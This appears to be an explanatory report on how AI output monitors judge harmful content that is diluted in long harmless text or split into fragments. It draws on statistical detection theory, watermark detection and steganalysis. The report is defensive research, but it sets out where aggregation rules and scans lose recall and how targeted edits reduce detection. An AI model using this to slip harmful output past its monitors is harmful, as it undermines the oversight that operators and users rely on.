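# How output monitors judge harmful content that is diluted or split into fragments

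## What does an output monitor judge, and what are dilution and fragmentation?

An output monitor is a system that checks whether text written by an AI model or a person is harmful. It is separate from the model that writes the text. Companies that offer products such as chatbots, which are built on large language models (LLMs, the AI systems that generate text), run these monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not always work. Websites use similar systems to moderate what people post.

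An output monitor's decision is simplest when a text is short and harmful throughout. It gets harder when the harmful part is a small share of a long text, when it is spread over several places, or when the parts are harmful only in combination. Dilution means surrounding harmful content with harmless text so that it makes up a smaller share of the whole. Fragmentation means splitting harmful content into separate parts, within one text or over several requests. Either can be deliberate, but dilution also happens by accident, for instance when a long and mostly useful answer contains two harmful sentences.

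### From score to verdict

Many services run one classifier on the user's request and another on the model's answer. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, explain why checking the request is not enough. A conversation can escalate slowly, the model may read web pages and documents the user never wrote, and an ordinary question can lead to an answer that becomes harmful several paragraphs in.

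A monitor usually returns a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the text is to be harmful. The operator picks a threshold, and a score above it produces the verdict "unsafe". HaloGuard 2.0 scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response, so it also needs an aggregation rule, which turns many scores into one verdict. Once this rule produces an "unsafe" verdict, the verdict stays the same whatever the model writes afterwards. The application can then stop the answer, replace the rest of it with something safe, or let it finish and send it for review.

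The operator chooses the threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. The right threshold for user queries may be wrong for model responses, so the monitor in *PGuard* (2026) has a separate threshold for each.

### Kinds of monitor

A guardrail model is a language model trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are well-known examples. Lenin and colleagues compare guardrail models that range from about half a billion to 27 billion parameters, so the largest need far more compute to run than the smallest.

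A prompted language model does the same job without special training. The operator writes instructions, appends the text to be judged and reads the model's answer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used Google's general-purpose Gemini models this way in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their monitor returns a verdict instead of a score, so the operator doesn't set a threshold.

Some systems fall between these two. OpenAI trained its gpt-oss-safeguard models to reason from a written policy that the operator supplies, so the operator can change the rules without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power. OpenAI uses smaller classifiers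 to choose which content a similar internal model reads, and sometimes runs that model in the background so that users do not have to wait.

A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it monitors, which are the numbers that model computes to produce its next word. The model computes them anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate monitor the size of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B.

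Operators combine monitors because some take less compute to run than others. In December 2025, Cunningham and colleagues ran a combined system on live traffic to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, recording its verdicts without acting on them. A probe scored all traffic and passed about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. The system then decided those cases using a weighted combination of the two scores. Overall, the combined system flagged 0.05% of queries.

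### The unit of judgement

Output monitors differ in how much text each score covers. Of eight guards that Lenin and colleagues compared, five judge the full response at once and three score every token.

A monitor that scores every token can base each score on all the text so far. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained their output classifier to estimate at each token, from the text up to that point, whether the full response is harmful. Because that text grows with each token, a monitor of this type can still be given a passage in which harmful content is diluted.

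Some monitors judge units larger than a token but smaller than the whole response. The guard in *SentGuard* (2026) works sentence by sentence. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) cuts long texts into chunks of 64 to 512 words, runs a guardrail model on each chunk separately, and flags the text if the model judges any chunk unsafe.

Other monitors judge more than the response alone. An exchange classifier judges a response together with the prompt that produced it. The prompt can matter a great deal, since a line like "here is the recipe" means little without knowing what the user asked for. A stateful monitor keeps a record of earlier messages or requests and judges them together, and it can cover an account's whole history.

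### Recall, false positives and base rates

Two rates describe how well a monitor performs at a given threshold. Recall is the fraction of harmful items it flags. The false positive rate is the fraction of harmless items it flags. Some papers, such as *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), report the miss rate, which is one minus recall, instead of recall.

The unit of judgement affects both rates. *SentGuard*, for example, counts a safe response as a false positive if the monitor flags it at any point as the text grows, so a long harmless answer has more chances to be wrongly flagged than a short one.

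Neither rate tells an operator how many flags will be correct. That depends on the base rate, the fraction of all items that are in fact harmful. Write *r* for recall, *f* for the false positive rate and *b* for the base rate. The fraction of flags that are correct, known as precision, is then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Suppose a service produces 1,000,000 responses a day and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate catches 90 of the 100, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless responses. Fewer than 1% of its flags are correct, so a human reviewer would have to open about 112 flagged responses to find each harmful one. Perfect recall would add only ten correct flags. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05% would leave about 500 false flags and make roughly 15% of all flags correct.

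Benchmarks tend to hide how much a low base rate reduces the share of flags that are correct, because their builders include many harmful examples. In the six English test sets that Lenin and colleagues use, between 16.7% and 57.4% of the responses are unsafe. In their multilingual set, 16.6% are unsafe, and the monitor has 92.5% recall and a false positive rate of 6.1%. It makes 1,482 false positives and 360 misses, and about three quarters of its flags are correct. With the same recall and false positive rate but a base rate of 0.1%, about 1.5% of its flags would be correct.

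Developers often fix the threshold on harmless traffic before measuring recall. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, sets every monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 benign prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Cunningham and colleagues calibrate most of their classifiers to 0.1% on the same collection. When Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold, they weight false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The system that Sharma and colleagues built raised refusals on production traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but the later Anthropic team considered that high enough to limit its use.

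Any remedy for dilution has to stay within the same limit on false positives. A monitor that catches every buried harmful passage but also flags one harmless text in twenty is of little use to a service where harmful texts are rare.

### Three ways for harm to hide

Using spoilers as a harmless stand-in for harmful content makes the cases easier to compare. A hypothetical film magazine forbids spoilers and runs a monitor over its 3,000-word reviews of a new detective film.

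A 3,000-word film review names the murderer in one 20-word sentence. The rest covers the acting, the camera work and the director's earlier films. The harmful share, meaning harmful words divided by total words, is 20/3,000, or about 0.7%. Chen and colleagues use the same ratio to measure dilution in their tests.

Another review contains five such sentences, several hundred words apart, and each gives away a different twist. The harmful share of this review is about 3.3%. Any of the five sentences would break the magazine's rule on its own.

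A third review never names the murderer. Near the beginning, the critic mentions that the detective is looking for a left-handed killer, which the trailer also reveals. About 2,000 words later, the critic praises the actor who plays the gardener for learning to write with his left hand. An editor would pass either remark on its own, but a reader who puts them together knows that the gardener is the murderer. This is an example of composed harm, which appears only when someone reads or uses the parts together.

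The single spoiler is diluted. The five scattered spoilers are both diluted and fragmented. The remarks about the gardener are an example of fragmentation with composed harm, and the 2,000 words between them also dilute them.

These cases differ in whether a small window of the text can contain the harm. The sentence that names the murderer makes up 0.7% of the words in the full review, 10% of a 200-word window around it, and 100% of a window that holds only that sentence. A smaller window also raises the share of each of the five scattered spoilers, and a monitor that reads window by window has five chances to find one. In both cases one window can hold all the evidence, and the practical problems are how to choose the window and how many false positives the extra verdicts will produce.

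In the gardener example, the shortest window that holds both remarks is about 2,000 words long, and nearly all of it is harmless. Smaller windows are worse because none of them can contain both remarks. If the critic had put the remarks in two separate reviews, no window on either review would contain both, and the monitor would need a record of both reviews. The share of harmful sentences is not much help either, because it is zero when each sentence is judged on its own.

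Even a monitor that sees both remarks has to connect them. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test set of step-by-step plans by AI agents, includes an example from university admissions. The steps include publishing the criteria, revising the weights in the scoring rubric and discussing how well applicants fit with members of the faculty. Each step is normal procedure, but together they suggest that someone is preparing to pre-select candidates with ties to particular professors. A monitor could see every step and still find nothing to flag if it can't infer their purpose.

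Some texts fall between dilution and fragmentation. Their scattered passages can each look slightly suspicious but become clearly harmful only when read together, so a small window holds some of the evidence but perhaps not enough for a verdict.

### Tests on prompts and tests on outputs

Much of the published evidence about monitors comes from prompts, the text that goes into a model, rather than responses, the text that comes out. Each result therefore needs a label saying which the researchers tested. Chen and colleagues drew their material from 17 existing safety benchmarks, of which ten test only prompts, five test both prompts and responses, and two test only responses. The responses are also short, averaging between about 60 and 272 words. To make them longer, Chen and colleagues padded them with Wikipedia text, which gives precise control over the harmful share but does not reproduce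 the way a model writes a long answer.

Research on probes also tends to focus on inputs. Kramár and colleagues study only input monitoring and leave outputs to future work. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also study only prompts. They do so because a prompt classifier reads the same text as the model it protects, so the two can share computation, and because prompts make up the vast majority of the tokens that such a system processes.

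Results on prompts may well carry over in part to outputs, since a guardrail model often processes both in the same way, but there are good reasons not to assume this. A prompt is complete when the monitor reads it, whereas a monitor on a live answer must decide before the text is finished, as *Predict, Don't React* (2026) points out. Prompt tests can also credit a monitor for catching requests that the model would have refused anyway. Karne found that seven monitors caught such requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as requests the model would have answered.

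Judging responses also seems harder than judging prompts. On the WildGuardTest benchmark, Lenin and colleagues report an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, here out of 100) of 95.9 for their prompt guard and 71.9 for a response guard of the same size. The scores are much closer on another benchmark, HarmBench, at 98.7 and 96.4. They caution that the two guards are tested against different sets of labels, so the figures compare the tasks rather than the models.

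A test on responses can end up measuring how a guard reacts to the prompt. Lenin and colleagues took 332 prompts and gave each one a safe answer and an answer that turns harmful partway through. An early version of their guard, trained on ordinary data, flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of the pairs. It flagged both answers in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%, and it never flagged the safe answer alone. They concluded that the guard's verdicts depended mostly on the prompt. Only 2.2% of the unsafe responses in its training data contained any safe text before the harm began, so training did little to discourage this.

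## Why does a harmful passage get harder to detect as harmless text grows around it?

Adding harmless text around a harmful passage leaves the evidence in that passage intact, but it makes detection harder because each added segment also gets a score, and some harmless segments score high by chance. A monitor with a fixed false positive rate has to limit how often those chance scores trigger a flag, which lowers recall by an amount that depends on the aggregation rule.

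### The sum and the maximum

Suppose a monitor splits a text into *n* equal-length segments and gives each an independent score. The scores of harmless segments follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About one harmless segment in 44 scores above 2, and about one in 100,000 scores above 4.26. The scores of the *k* harmful segments follow the same curve shifted up by *m*. The harmful share of the text is *k*/*n*, and *m* measures how clearly harmful segments stand out from harmless ones.

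One possible rule adds up all the scores. (For texts of a given length, averaging them leads to the same verdicts.) In a harmless text the sum has mean 0 and standard deviation √*n*, because the variances of independent scores add. The harmful segments raise the sum by *km*. Measured in standard deviations, they shift it by

shift = *km* / √*n*.

A 1% false positive rate puts the threshold at 2.33 standard deviations. If harmless padding makes the text four times as long, the harmful passage shifts the score by half as many standard deviations. Steganalysis, the detection of hidden messages, has a square root law of the same form.

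Another rule uses only the highest score. Its threshold *t* must be high enough that all *n* scores of a harmless text stay below it 99% of the time. This threshold grows very slowly with *n*, roughly as √(2 ln *n*). It is 3.72 for 100 segments, 4.26 for 1,000 and 4.75 for 10,000.

If 5 of a text's 1,000 segments are harmful and each stands out clearly (*m* = 4), the sum shifts by 20/31.6, or 0.63 standard deviations. A monitor that uses the sum detects only 4.5% of such texts, against a false positive rate of 1%. With the maximum rule, each harmful segment has a 39.6% chance of exceeding the threshold of 4.26. The chance that all five stay below it is 0.604⁵, or about 8%, so the monitor detects about 92% of such texts.

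If a text of the same length instead has 200 harmful segments that are each only slightly suspicious (*m* = 0.5), the sum shifts by 100/31.6, or 3.16 standard deviations, and the monitor detects 80% of such texts. Each harmful segment has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of scoring above 4.26, so the maximum rule detects only about 2.4% of these texts, including chance alarms from the other 800 segments.

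Concentrated harm and spread-out harm therefore need opposite rules. An operator who doesn't know which kind to expect can run both rules, each at a false positive rate of 0.5%, so that their combined rate is at most 1%. Together they still detect at least 87% of texts with concentrated harm and 72% of texts with spread-out harm.

The table shows what happens to the five clearly harmful segments as the text around them grows.

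| Segments in the text | Harmful share | Threshold for the maximum | Detected by the sum | Detected by the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 3.72 | 37% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 4.26 | 4.5% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 4.75 | 1.7% | 72% |

As harmless text is added, the sum rule loses nearly all of its recall by 1,000 segments, while the maximum rule loses about a quarter of its recall over a hundredfold increase in length.

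### Harm that is both rare and faint

Neither rule suits a text whose harmful segments are too few to move the sum and too faint to exceed the highest harmless scores. Statisticians call this problem sparse mixture detection, and *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) describes it with two parameters. The number of harmful segments is *k* = *n*^(1−β), so a larger β means rarer harm. The shift is *m* = √(2*r* ln *n*), so a larger *r* means clearer harm. In the case described here, β is above 1/2, so there are fewer than √*n* harmful segments, and *r* is below 1, so a typical harmful score is lower than the highest harmless one.

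For each β between 1/2 and 1 there is a smallest *r* at which detection is possible, known as the detection boundary:

- *r* = β − 1/2, for β up to 3/4
- *r* = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β above 3/4.

Above the boundary, some test has false positive and miss rates that both fall to zero as *n* grows. Below it, no test does better than guessing, because every test's false positive rate and miss rate add up to 1. Yuri Ingster derived this boundary first and Jin found it independently, according to *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021).

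The maximum rule reaches the boundary only when β is at least 3/4, which means 10 or fewer harmful segments in a text of 10,000. With between 10 and 100 harmful segments, it needs clearer harm than the best possible test does. When *k* and *m* are known, the best test compares how likely the scores are with and without harm, but a monitor doesn't know *k* or *m* in advance.

Donoho and Jin's solution, higher criticism, takes its name from a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 significance tests and is proud that 11 come out significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague remarks that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey's idea was to test whether the number of significant results is itself surprising. Donoho and Jin do this at many significance levels and keep the largest surprise. Give each segment a p-value, the probability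 that a harmless segment would score at least as high. Then

HC = the maximum over α of √*n* × (share of p-values at or below α, minus α) / √(α(1 − α)).

This statistic works everywhere above the detection boundary without being told *k* or *m*.

The settings of one of their simulations show where the extra evidence comes from. Among a million scores, 1,000 are shifted by 2.04. At a 1% false positive rate, the sum would detect this about 39% of the time and the maximum about 17%. A million harmless scores would include about 23 above 4.07, which is twice the shift. The 1,000 shifted scores add about 21 more, an excess of more than four standard deviations. Donoho and Jin prove that for faint signals the most informative threshold is twice the shift, which a small fraction of harmful scores exceed and a much smaller fraction of harmless ones.

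A monitor can sometimes detect harm without locating it. In the same example, about half of the 44 or so scores above 4.07 are harmless, and 979 of the 1,000 harmful segments score below that cut-off. Lowering the cut-off to catch most of them would also flag thousands of harmless segments. In general, a cut-off that most harmful scores pass also lets through about *n*^(1−*r*) harmless ones, so most of the selected scores are harmful only if *r* is greater than β. When *r* is between the detection boundary and β, a monitor could justify flagging a text but could not show a human reviewer which passages were harmful.

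These results are about very large *n*, and the boundary can be a poor guide for a chatbot's answer, which has perhaps a few hundred sentences. Donoho and Jin calculate one case inside the detectable region, with β = 1/2 and *r* = 0.05. Even with ten billion scores, the expected signal is 2.29, below the 2.50 that their formula gives as the typical size of the statistic when there is no signal.

### Scanning for harm in one place

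None of these rules uses a segment's position. Position is valuable evidence when the harmful segments are next to each other, as when one paragraph of a long answer is harmful.

Suppose 20 neighbouring segments out of 1,000 are harmful, with *m* = 1. The product *km* is 20, as in the first example, so the sum again detects 4.5%, while the maximum detects about 2%. A window that covers exactly those 20 segments does much better, because its standardised sum shifts by 20/√20, or 4.47, however much text surrounds it. Since the passage's location is unknown, the monitor has to try all 981 window positions, and a threshold of 4.26 keeps the overall false positive rate within 1%. The correctly placed window passes this threshold 58% of the time, and windows that partly overlap the passage raise the detection rate slightly.

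The highest standardised sum over all windows is a scan statistic. *Calibrating the scan statistic with size-dependent critical values* (2021) describes it as the standard tool for finding a signal at an unknown location in a sequence. The method goes back to Joseph Naus, who worked with windows of fixed length. *On the Asymptotic Distribution of the Scan Statistic for Empirical Distributions* (2019) points out that the length of the anomalous stretch is almost always unknown in practice.

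Trying every length and position gives about 500,000 windows for a text of 1,000 segments. Treating each window as a separate test would raise the threshold to 5.49, and the correct window would pass only 15% of the time. That correction is too strict, because overlapping windows share most of their scores. A monitor can also try fewer windows. *Efficiently Identifying Watermarked Segments in Mixed-Source Texts* (2024) uses a set of intervals whose number grows only in proportion to the text's length. Every passage fully contains at least one interval that is a quarter of its length or longer. In the worst case, this halves the standardised shift.

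As a rule of thumb, a scan can find a passage of *k* segments in a text of *n* segments when the passage's average shift is above about √(2 ln *n* / *k*), the scale that *Distribution-Free Detection of Structured Anomalies* (2015) uses for the problem. Longer harmful passages can therefore be found at a smaller average shift. In a text of 1,000 segments, the threshold is about 0.83 for a passage of 20 segments and 0.37 for a passage of 100. A scan helps little when the harmful segments are far apart, because any window long enough to hold them all is mostly harmless text.

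### A test on real text: watermarks

Text watermarks allow a cleaner test of this theory than harmful content does, because researchers know exactly what the signal is and where they put it. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a language model adds as it writes. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) tests a scheme in which a pseudo-random rule marks a quarter of the vocabulary as "green" before each token, and the model picks green tokens more often than it otherwise would. A human writer, who doesn't know the rule, picks a green token about a quarter of the time. The standard detector is a sum rule that counts the green tokens in the whole text and compares the count with a quarter of the total.

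Kirchenbauer and colleagues pasted watermarked passages into human-written documents and compared the standard detector with WinMax, a scan statistic that searches for the continuous span with the most significant excess of green tokens. The two detectors performed about equally well, except that WinMax was clearly better when only 10% of the text was watermarked.

The model explains why the advantage appeared so late. If the watermarked text is a single piece making up a share *s* of the whole, the standardised shift in a window on that piece is 1/√*s* times the shift in the whole text, or twice as large at a share of 25% and 3.2 times as large at 10%. If the watermarked text is split into three equal pieces, the shift in a window on one of them is only 1.15 times as large at 25% and 1.8 times as large at 10%. WinMax also needs a higher threshold because it tries so many windows, so a small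 gain in the shift brings no benefit.

Detectors that did not use a watermark did worse on this kind of mixed text. One looked texts up in a database of everything the model had written, and another was a trained classifier. When the model had written only 10% of each document, both performed poorly as documents grew longer, while WinMax kept improving.

Changing a word in watermarked text can also erase the evidence in the words that follow, because each token's score depends on the few tokens before it. In *Robust Detection of Watermarks for Large Language Models Under Human Edits*, Li, Ruan and colleagues (2024) replaced 5% of the tokens in 400-token texts with synonyms. At a 1% false positive rate, a detector that adds up the token scores then caught 64.7% of the texts, down from 87.8%.

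They propose a goodness-of-fit test, which compares the whole distribution of scores with the distribution expected from unwatermarked text. The test sorts the tokens' p-values and finds the point where small p-values are most over-represented, ignoring the very smallest because they make the result unstable. Higher criticism is a special case. To compare their test with sum rules, they let the share of tokens that still carry a signal shrink as *n*^(−*p*), where *n* is the number of tokens, and the model's uncertainty about its next token shrink as *n*^(−*q*). A model that is nearly certain of the next word has little room to add a watermark. Their test works when *q* + 2*p* is below 1, which is the limit for any test, while sum rules need *q* + *p* to be below 1/2. With *q* = 0.2 and 10,000 tokens, very roughly 2.5% of tokens must still carry the signal for the goodness-of-fit test to work,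 compared with 6.3% for a sum.

How much the goodness-of-fit test improves on sum rules in real text depends on how faint the signal is. When the model wrote very predictably, sum rules missed about 60% of unedited 400-token texts, while the best version of the goodness-of-fit test missed about 30%. When the model wrote more freely, Scott Aaronson's older sum rule did slightly better. In recited poems with randomly substituted tokens, the goodness-of-fit test still worked with an average of up to 39.5% of tokens replaced, compared with 38.0% for Aaronson's rule. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025), which covers eight such tests and three kinds of watermark, also finds that they can match or beat existing detectors. The theory therefore correctly predicts which rule works better when the signal is sparse and faint, but the choice hardly matters in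 easier conditions.

Watermark research also confirms that locating a signal is harder than detecting it. In *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*, Blanchet, Cai and colleagues (2026) distinguish between detection, which means deciding whether any watermark survives, discovery, which means picking out at least one marked token while the proportion of wrong picks shrinks to zero, and classification, which means separating all marked tokens from unmarked ones. They prove that discovery is possible under only some of the conditions that allow detection. Classification is impossible throughout the range they study, at least for methods that judge each token by its own score, because catching the weakly marked tokens always brings in too many unmarked ones.

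*Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (2025) proves that the share of a text that is watermarked cannot be determined under the green-token scheme. The green count reflects the number of tokens that carry the watermark multiplied by how strongly they carry it, so a few strongly marked tokens can look the same as many weakly marked ones. A moderation monitor that adds up scores has the same problem, since the sum depends only on the product *km*. A reviewer cannot tell from a high total whether the text contains one very harmful paragraph or is faintly suspicious throughout.

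### Where moderation departs from the model

How unmarked text will score on a watermark detector is known in advance, but how harmless text scores on a moderation monitor has to be estimated from examples. Kashtan and Kipnis (2023) faced the same problem in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, where they looked for human-written sentences in GPT-3.5 articles that had no watermark. They scored each sentence by how unlikely it was under a second language model, used other machine-written text to convert the scores into p-values, and combined these with higher criticism. This method could detect some edited articles even when they had only 50 sentences and 10% of those were human-written. It was more accurate than a trained classifier or the smallest p-value alone, which is equivalent to the maximum rule.

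The maximum rule also needs a lot of reference data. In a separate test, Kashtan and Kipnis used 18 biographies that a human editor had revised. They had only around a hundred reference sentences for most sentence lengths, so no p-value could be much smaller than 0.01. After they corrected for the number of sentences, the smallest p-value was not significant in any of the biographies. A moderation team setting the maximum's threshold for 1,000 segments would likewise need to know the score that only one in 100,000 harmless segments exceeds. Estimating that score takes several hundred thousand harmless examples, or a risky guess about the shape of the score distribution.

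Harmless text also varies by subject, and accuracy in Kashtan and Kipnis's tests differed significantly between topics. In the test on biographies, the higher criticism statistic was larger for every revised version than for its original. But with a nominal false positive rate of 5% and the better of their two scoring models, the method flagged 12 of the revised versions and 3 of the 18 originals. That is more than the one false positive expected at that rate, though 18 originals is a small sample.

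Scores within a text are also correlated. For example, a harmless article about poisons may score slightly high in every paragraph because of its vocabulary. If every pair of scores among the 1,000 segments had a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation of their sum would more than triple. A monitor that kept the old threshold would then flag 24% of harmless texts instead of 1%. Raising the threshold to restore the 1% rate would reduce recall for the 200 faintly harmful segments from 80% to about 8.5%. Long texts don't average this noise away, because it affects all of their segments at once.

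Correlation between neighbouring sentences is a smaller problem, because higher criticism tolerates it fairly well. Other kinds of dependence can weaken the test, and Kashtan and Kipnis recommend setting the threshold on complete documents instead of relying on theory. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found a related problem even with watermarks. Repeated phrases produce repeated scores, so the real false positive rate was higher than the formula predicted until they stopped counting repeats.

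Context causes a deeper problem, because the model treats harm as a property of individual segments. In the film review that gives away the gardener, each of the two remarks is harmless alone, so *m* is 0 for both. The sum, the maximum, higher criticism and a scan therefore have no signal to detect. A sentence that would be alarming alone can also be harmless next to one that identifies it as a quotation or a warning. A monitor that reads each segment in context can correct some of these errors, but its scores are then no longer independent.

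The model treats *k* and *m* as fixed, but someone trying to evade a monitor can influence both. Li and colleagues measured the effect of targeted edits on watermarks. Detection was 64.7% when their 5% of edits fell on random tokens, and 30.2% when the edits fell on the tokens with the strongest signal. Choosing those tokens requires the secret key, which an ordinary user wouldn't have. Higher criticism, or running the sum and the maximum together, is harder to evade than either rule alone, because harm that avoids one is more likely to trigger the other. The detection boundary still guarantees that some harmful content can evade detection. The model can't show how much of that content would be useful to an evader, because it doesn't measure whether harmful content still serves its purpose when it is that rare and faint.

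## What has steganalysis learned about small messages in large covers?

Steganography hides a message, called the payload, inside something innocent, called the cover, such as a photograph, so that an observer doesn't notice there is a message. Steganalysis is the detection of such messages. *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019) describes a General Electric employee who emailed himself a picture of a sunset in 2018. The picture looked innocent to the company's intrusion detection system but contained 40 Excel and MATLAB files.

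Researchers often illustrate the problem with two prisoners who plan an escape through messages that a warden inspects. The warden only needs to decide whether there is a hidden message, not read it. An output monitor has a similar task when a long text contains a little harmful content. In steganalysis experiments, researchers insert the hidden message themselves, so they can measure exactly how detection changes as the message shrinks or the cover grows.

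### A limit on every detector

Ueli Maurer and Christian Cachin were the first to treat the warden's task as a hypothesis test, according to Che, Bakshi and Jaggi (2013), in *Reliable Deniable Communication*. Cachin measured security by the relative entropy between covers and altered covers,

D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where P(x) is the probability that an untouched cover takes the form x, and Q(x) is the same probability for an altered cover. If the two distributions are identical, D is zero and no detector can do better than guessing.

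A small D limits how well any possible detector can perform. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2021) uses a standard inequality which implies that the false positive rate and the miss rate add up to at least 1 − √(D/2). If D is 0.02, they add up to at least 0.9, so a warden who accepts a 1% false positive rate has a recall of at most 11%.

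### The square root law

Suppose a cover has *n* independent elements, such as pixels, and the sender changes a random fraction *g* of them. An unchanged element has the value x with probability p(x), and a changed one with probability q(x). Any given element of the altered cover therefore has the value x with probability p(x) + *g*(q(x) − p(x)).

Putting this into the formula for D and expanding it for small *g* gives a term in *g* and a term in *g*². The term in *g* is zero because p and q each add up to 1. For all *n* elements together, this leaves

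D ≈ *n* *g*² C / 2, where C = Σ (q(x) − p(x))² / p(x).

C measures how unusual the changed elements look. If the sender accepts a fixed risk D, the number of elements they can change is

*ng* = √(2D*n* / C).

Under this square root law, the number of changes can grow only with the square root of the cover's size if the risk is to stay the same. For example, suppose 20% of unchanged elements and 50% of changed ones have some rare value, so C is about 0.56. With D fixed at 0.02, the sender can change about 27 elements in a cover of 10,000 and about 53 in a cover of 40,000. Quadrupling the cover doubles the number of changes the sender can make but halves the rate, from 0.27% of the elements to 0.13%. The cause is the same as for the sum rule in the previous section.

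If the sender keeps the rate fixed, D grows in proportion to *n*, and a good enough detector will eventually be almost certain to catch them. Dilution instead keeps the message fixed and uses ever larger covers, so D shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

### Tests on real images

Ker, Pevný, Kodovský and Fridrich tested the law in *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008). They used three methods to hide payloads of various sizes in images of various sizes, measured detectability with four detectors, and found close agreement with the law.

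Vlasov repeated the experiment on JPEG images eleven years later, since both hiding and detection had improved. The JPEG detector from 2008 described each image with 274 numbers, while Vlasov's used 22,510. Vlasov tested one set of 9,539 photographs taken by one person with one camera, and another of 10,000 photographs from several cameras. Vlasov cropped the images to different sizes and let the payload follow one of four rules as the number of pixels *N* increased. A constant payload became harder to detect in larger images, and a payload proportional to *N* became easier to detect. Detection stayed roughly level when the payload grew as √*N* or √*N* log *N*. These two rules are hard to tell apart because log *N* rises by only 37% between 100,000 and 7 million pixels.

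Deep-learning detectors fit the law less well. In *A Study on the Invariance in Security Whatever the Dimension of Images*, Planolles, Chaumont and Comby (2023) used the version of the law with the logarithm to set payloads for two image sizes. If the law had held, neural networks trained separately for each size should have been equally accurate. Accuracy was 69% on 256 × 256 pixel images and 62% on 512 × 512 pixel images, where guessing gives 50%. They then searched for the rates at which another network had about the same accuracy at every size, between 76% and 77%.

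| Image size | Rate under the law (bits per pixel) | Rate found by search | Total payload at the rate found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 0.4 | 0.4 | about 26,000 bits |
| 512 × 512 | 0.225 | 0.320 | about 84,000 bits |
| 1024 × 1024 | 0.125 | 0.289 | about 303,000 bits |

Each time the image quadrupled in size, the equally detectable payload grew by a factor of 3.2 or 3.6, compared with slightly more than 2 under the law. Over the whole range, the payload grew roughly as *n* to the power 0.88. Planolles and colleagues conclude that their images did not meet the law's assumptions of very large covers with independent elements. Another possible reason is that 0.4 bits per pixel is a heavy payload, and the law is derived for small *g*. The networks may also have made poor use of the extra evidence in larger images.

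Differences in content are a less likely explanation. Planolles and colleagues chose each crop to have the same mix of smooth and textured areas as the original, because changes are easier to detect in smooth areas. *Payload Scaling for Adaptive Steganography* also stresses careful cropping. It found that a generalisation of the law to content-adaptive hiding methods was not tight enough at realistic image sizes.

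The law therefore predicts the direction of the effect more reliably than the exact exponent. Ker (2017), in *The square root law of steganography*, calls it a robust guide when used as a rule of thumb. El-Arsh and colleagues found that their theoretical limit on the payload was far below the rates at which practical methods seem to escape detection. They attribute this gap to the limit's assumption of the best possible detector, which may not exist yet.

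In the experiments with neural networks, the types of error also changed when the covers were an unfamiliar size. One network trained on 512 × 512 images wrongly flagged 29% of the clean images at 256 × 256 and 16% at 1024 × 1024. It missed 19% of the payloads in the smaller images and 31% in the larger ones. Its overall accuracy was about 76% at both sizes, so accuracy alone would not have revealed this shift. For two similar networks, adjusting the threshold did not improve accuracy on unfamiliar sizes. Training on a mixture of sizes made accuracy more even across sizes, though not equal.

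### When the law does not apply

A sender who knows the cover distribution exactly can make the altered elements follow it too. Then q equals p, C is zero, and the sender can alter any number of elements without raising D, so the safe payload grows in proportion to the cover's size. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* calls this linear growth well established but argues that nobody is likely to have such exact knowledge of covers as complex as photographs. It also extends the square root law from covers with independent elements to covers in which each element depends on its neighbours.

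The logarithm appears when the law is stated in bits of message instead of changes to the cover. In some models, each change can carry more bits as the cover grows, so the safe payload is proportional to √*n* log *n*. If a cover grows from one million elements to four million, the safe payload then increases by a factor of 2.2 instead of 2.

How much a sender can hide depends partly on what the detector knows about the channel. Che and colleagues study a sender who is either silent or transmitting over a noisy channel, while an observer listens through heavier noise than the receiver. If everyone knows the noise levels exactly, the sender can hide about √*n* bits in *n* uses of the channel. If the noise levels are known only to lie within a certain range, the sender can hide an amount proportional to *n*, because the observer can't tell whether a slight rise in noise is a message or a worse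 channel, even by listening for longer.

### Payloads spread over many covers

In batch steganography, the sender has many covers rather than one and decides how much of the payload to put in each. In pooled steganalysis, the warden scores every object and combines the scores into one verdict on the whole collection, as an output monitor's aggregation rule does with the parts of a text. Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* introduced both ideas in 2006 with the example of a criminal whose hard disk holds many pictures. If the police test each picture separately, some will test positive even if the owner is innocent.

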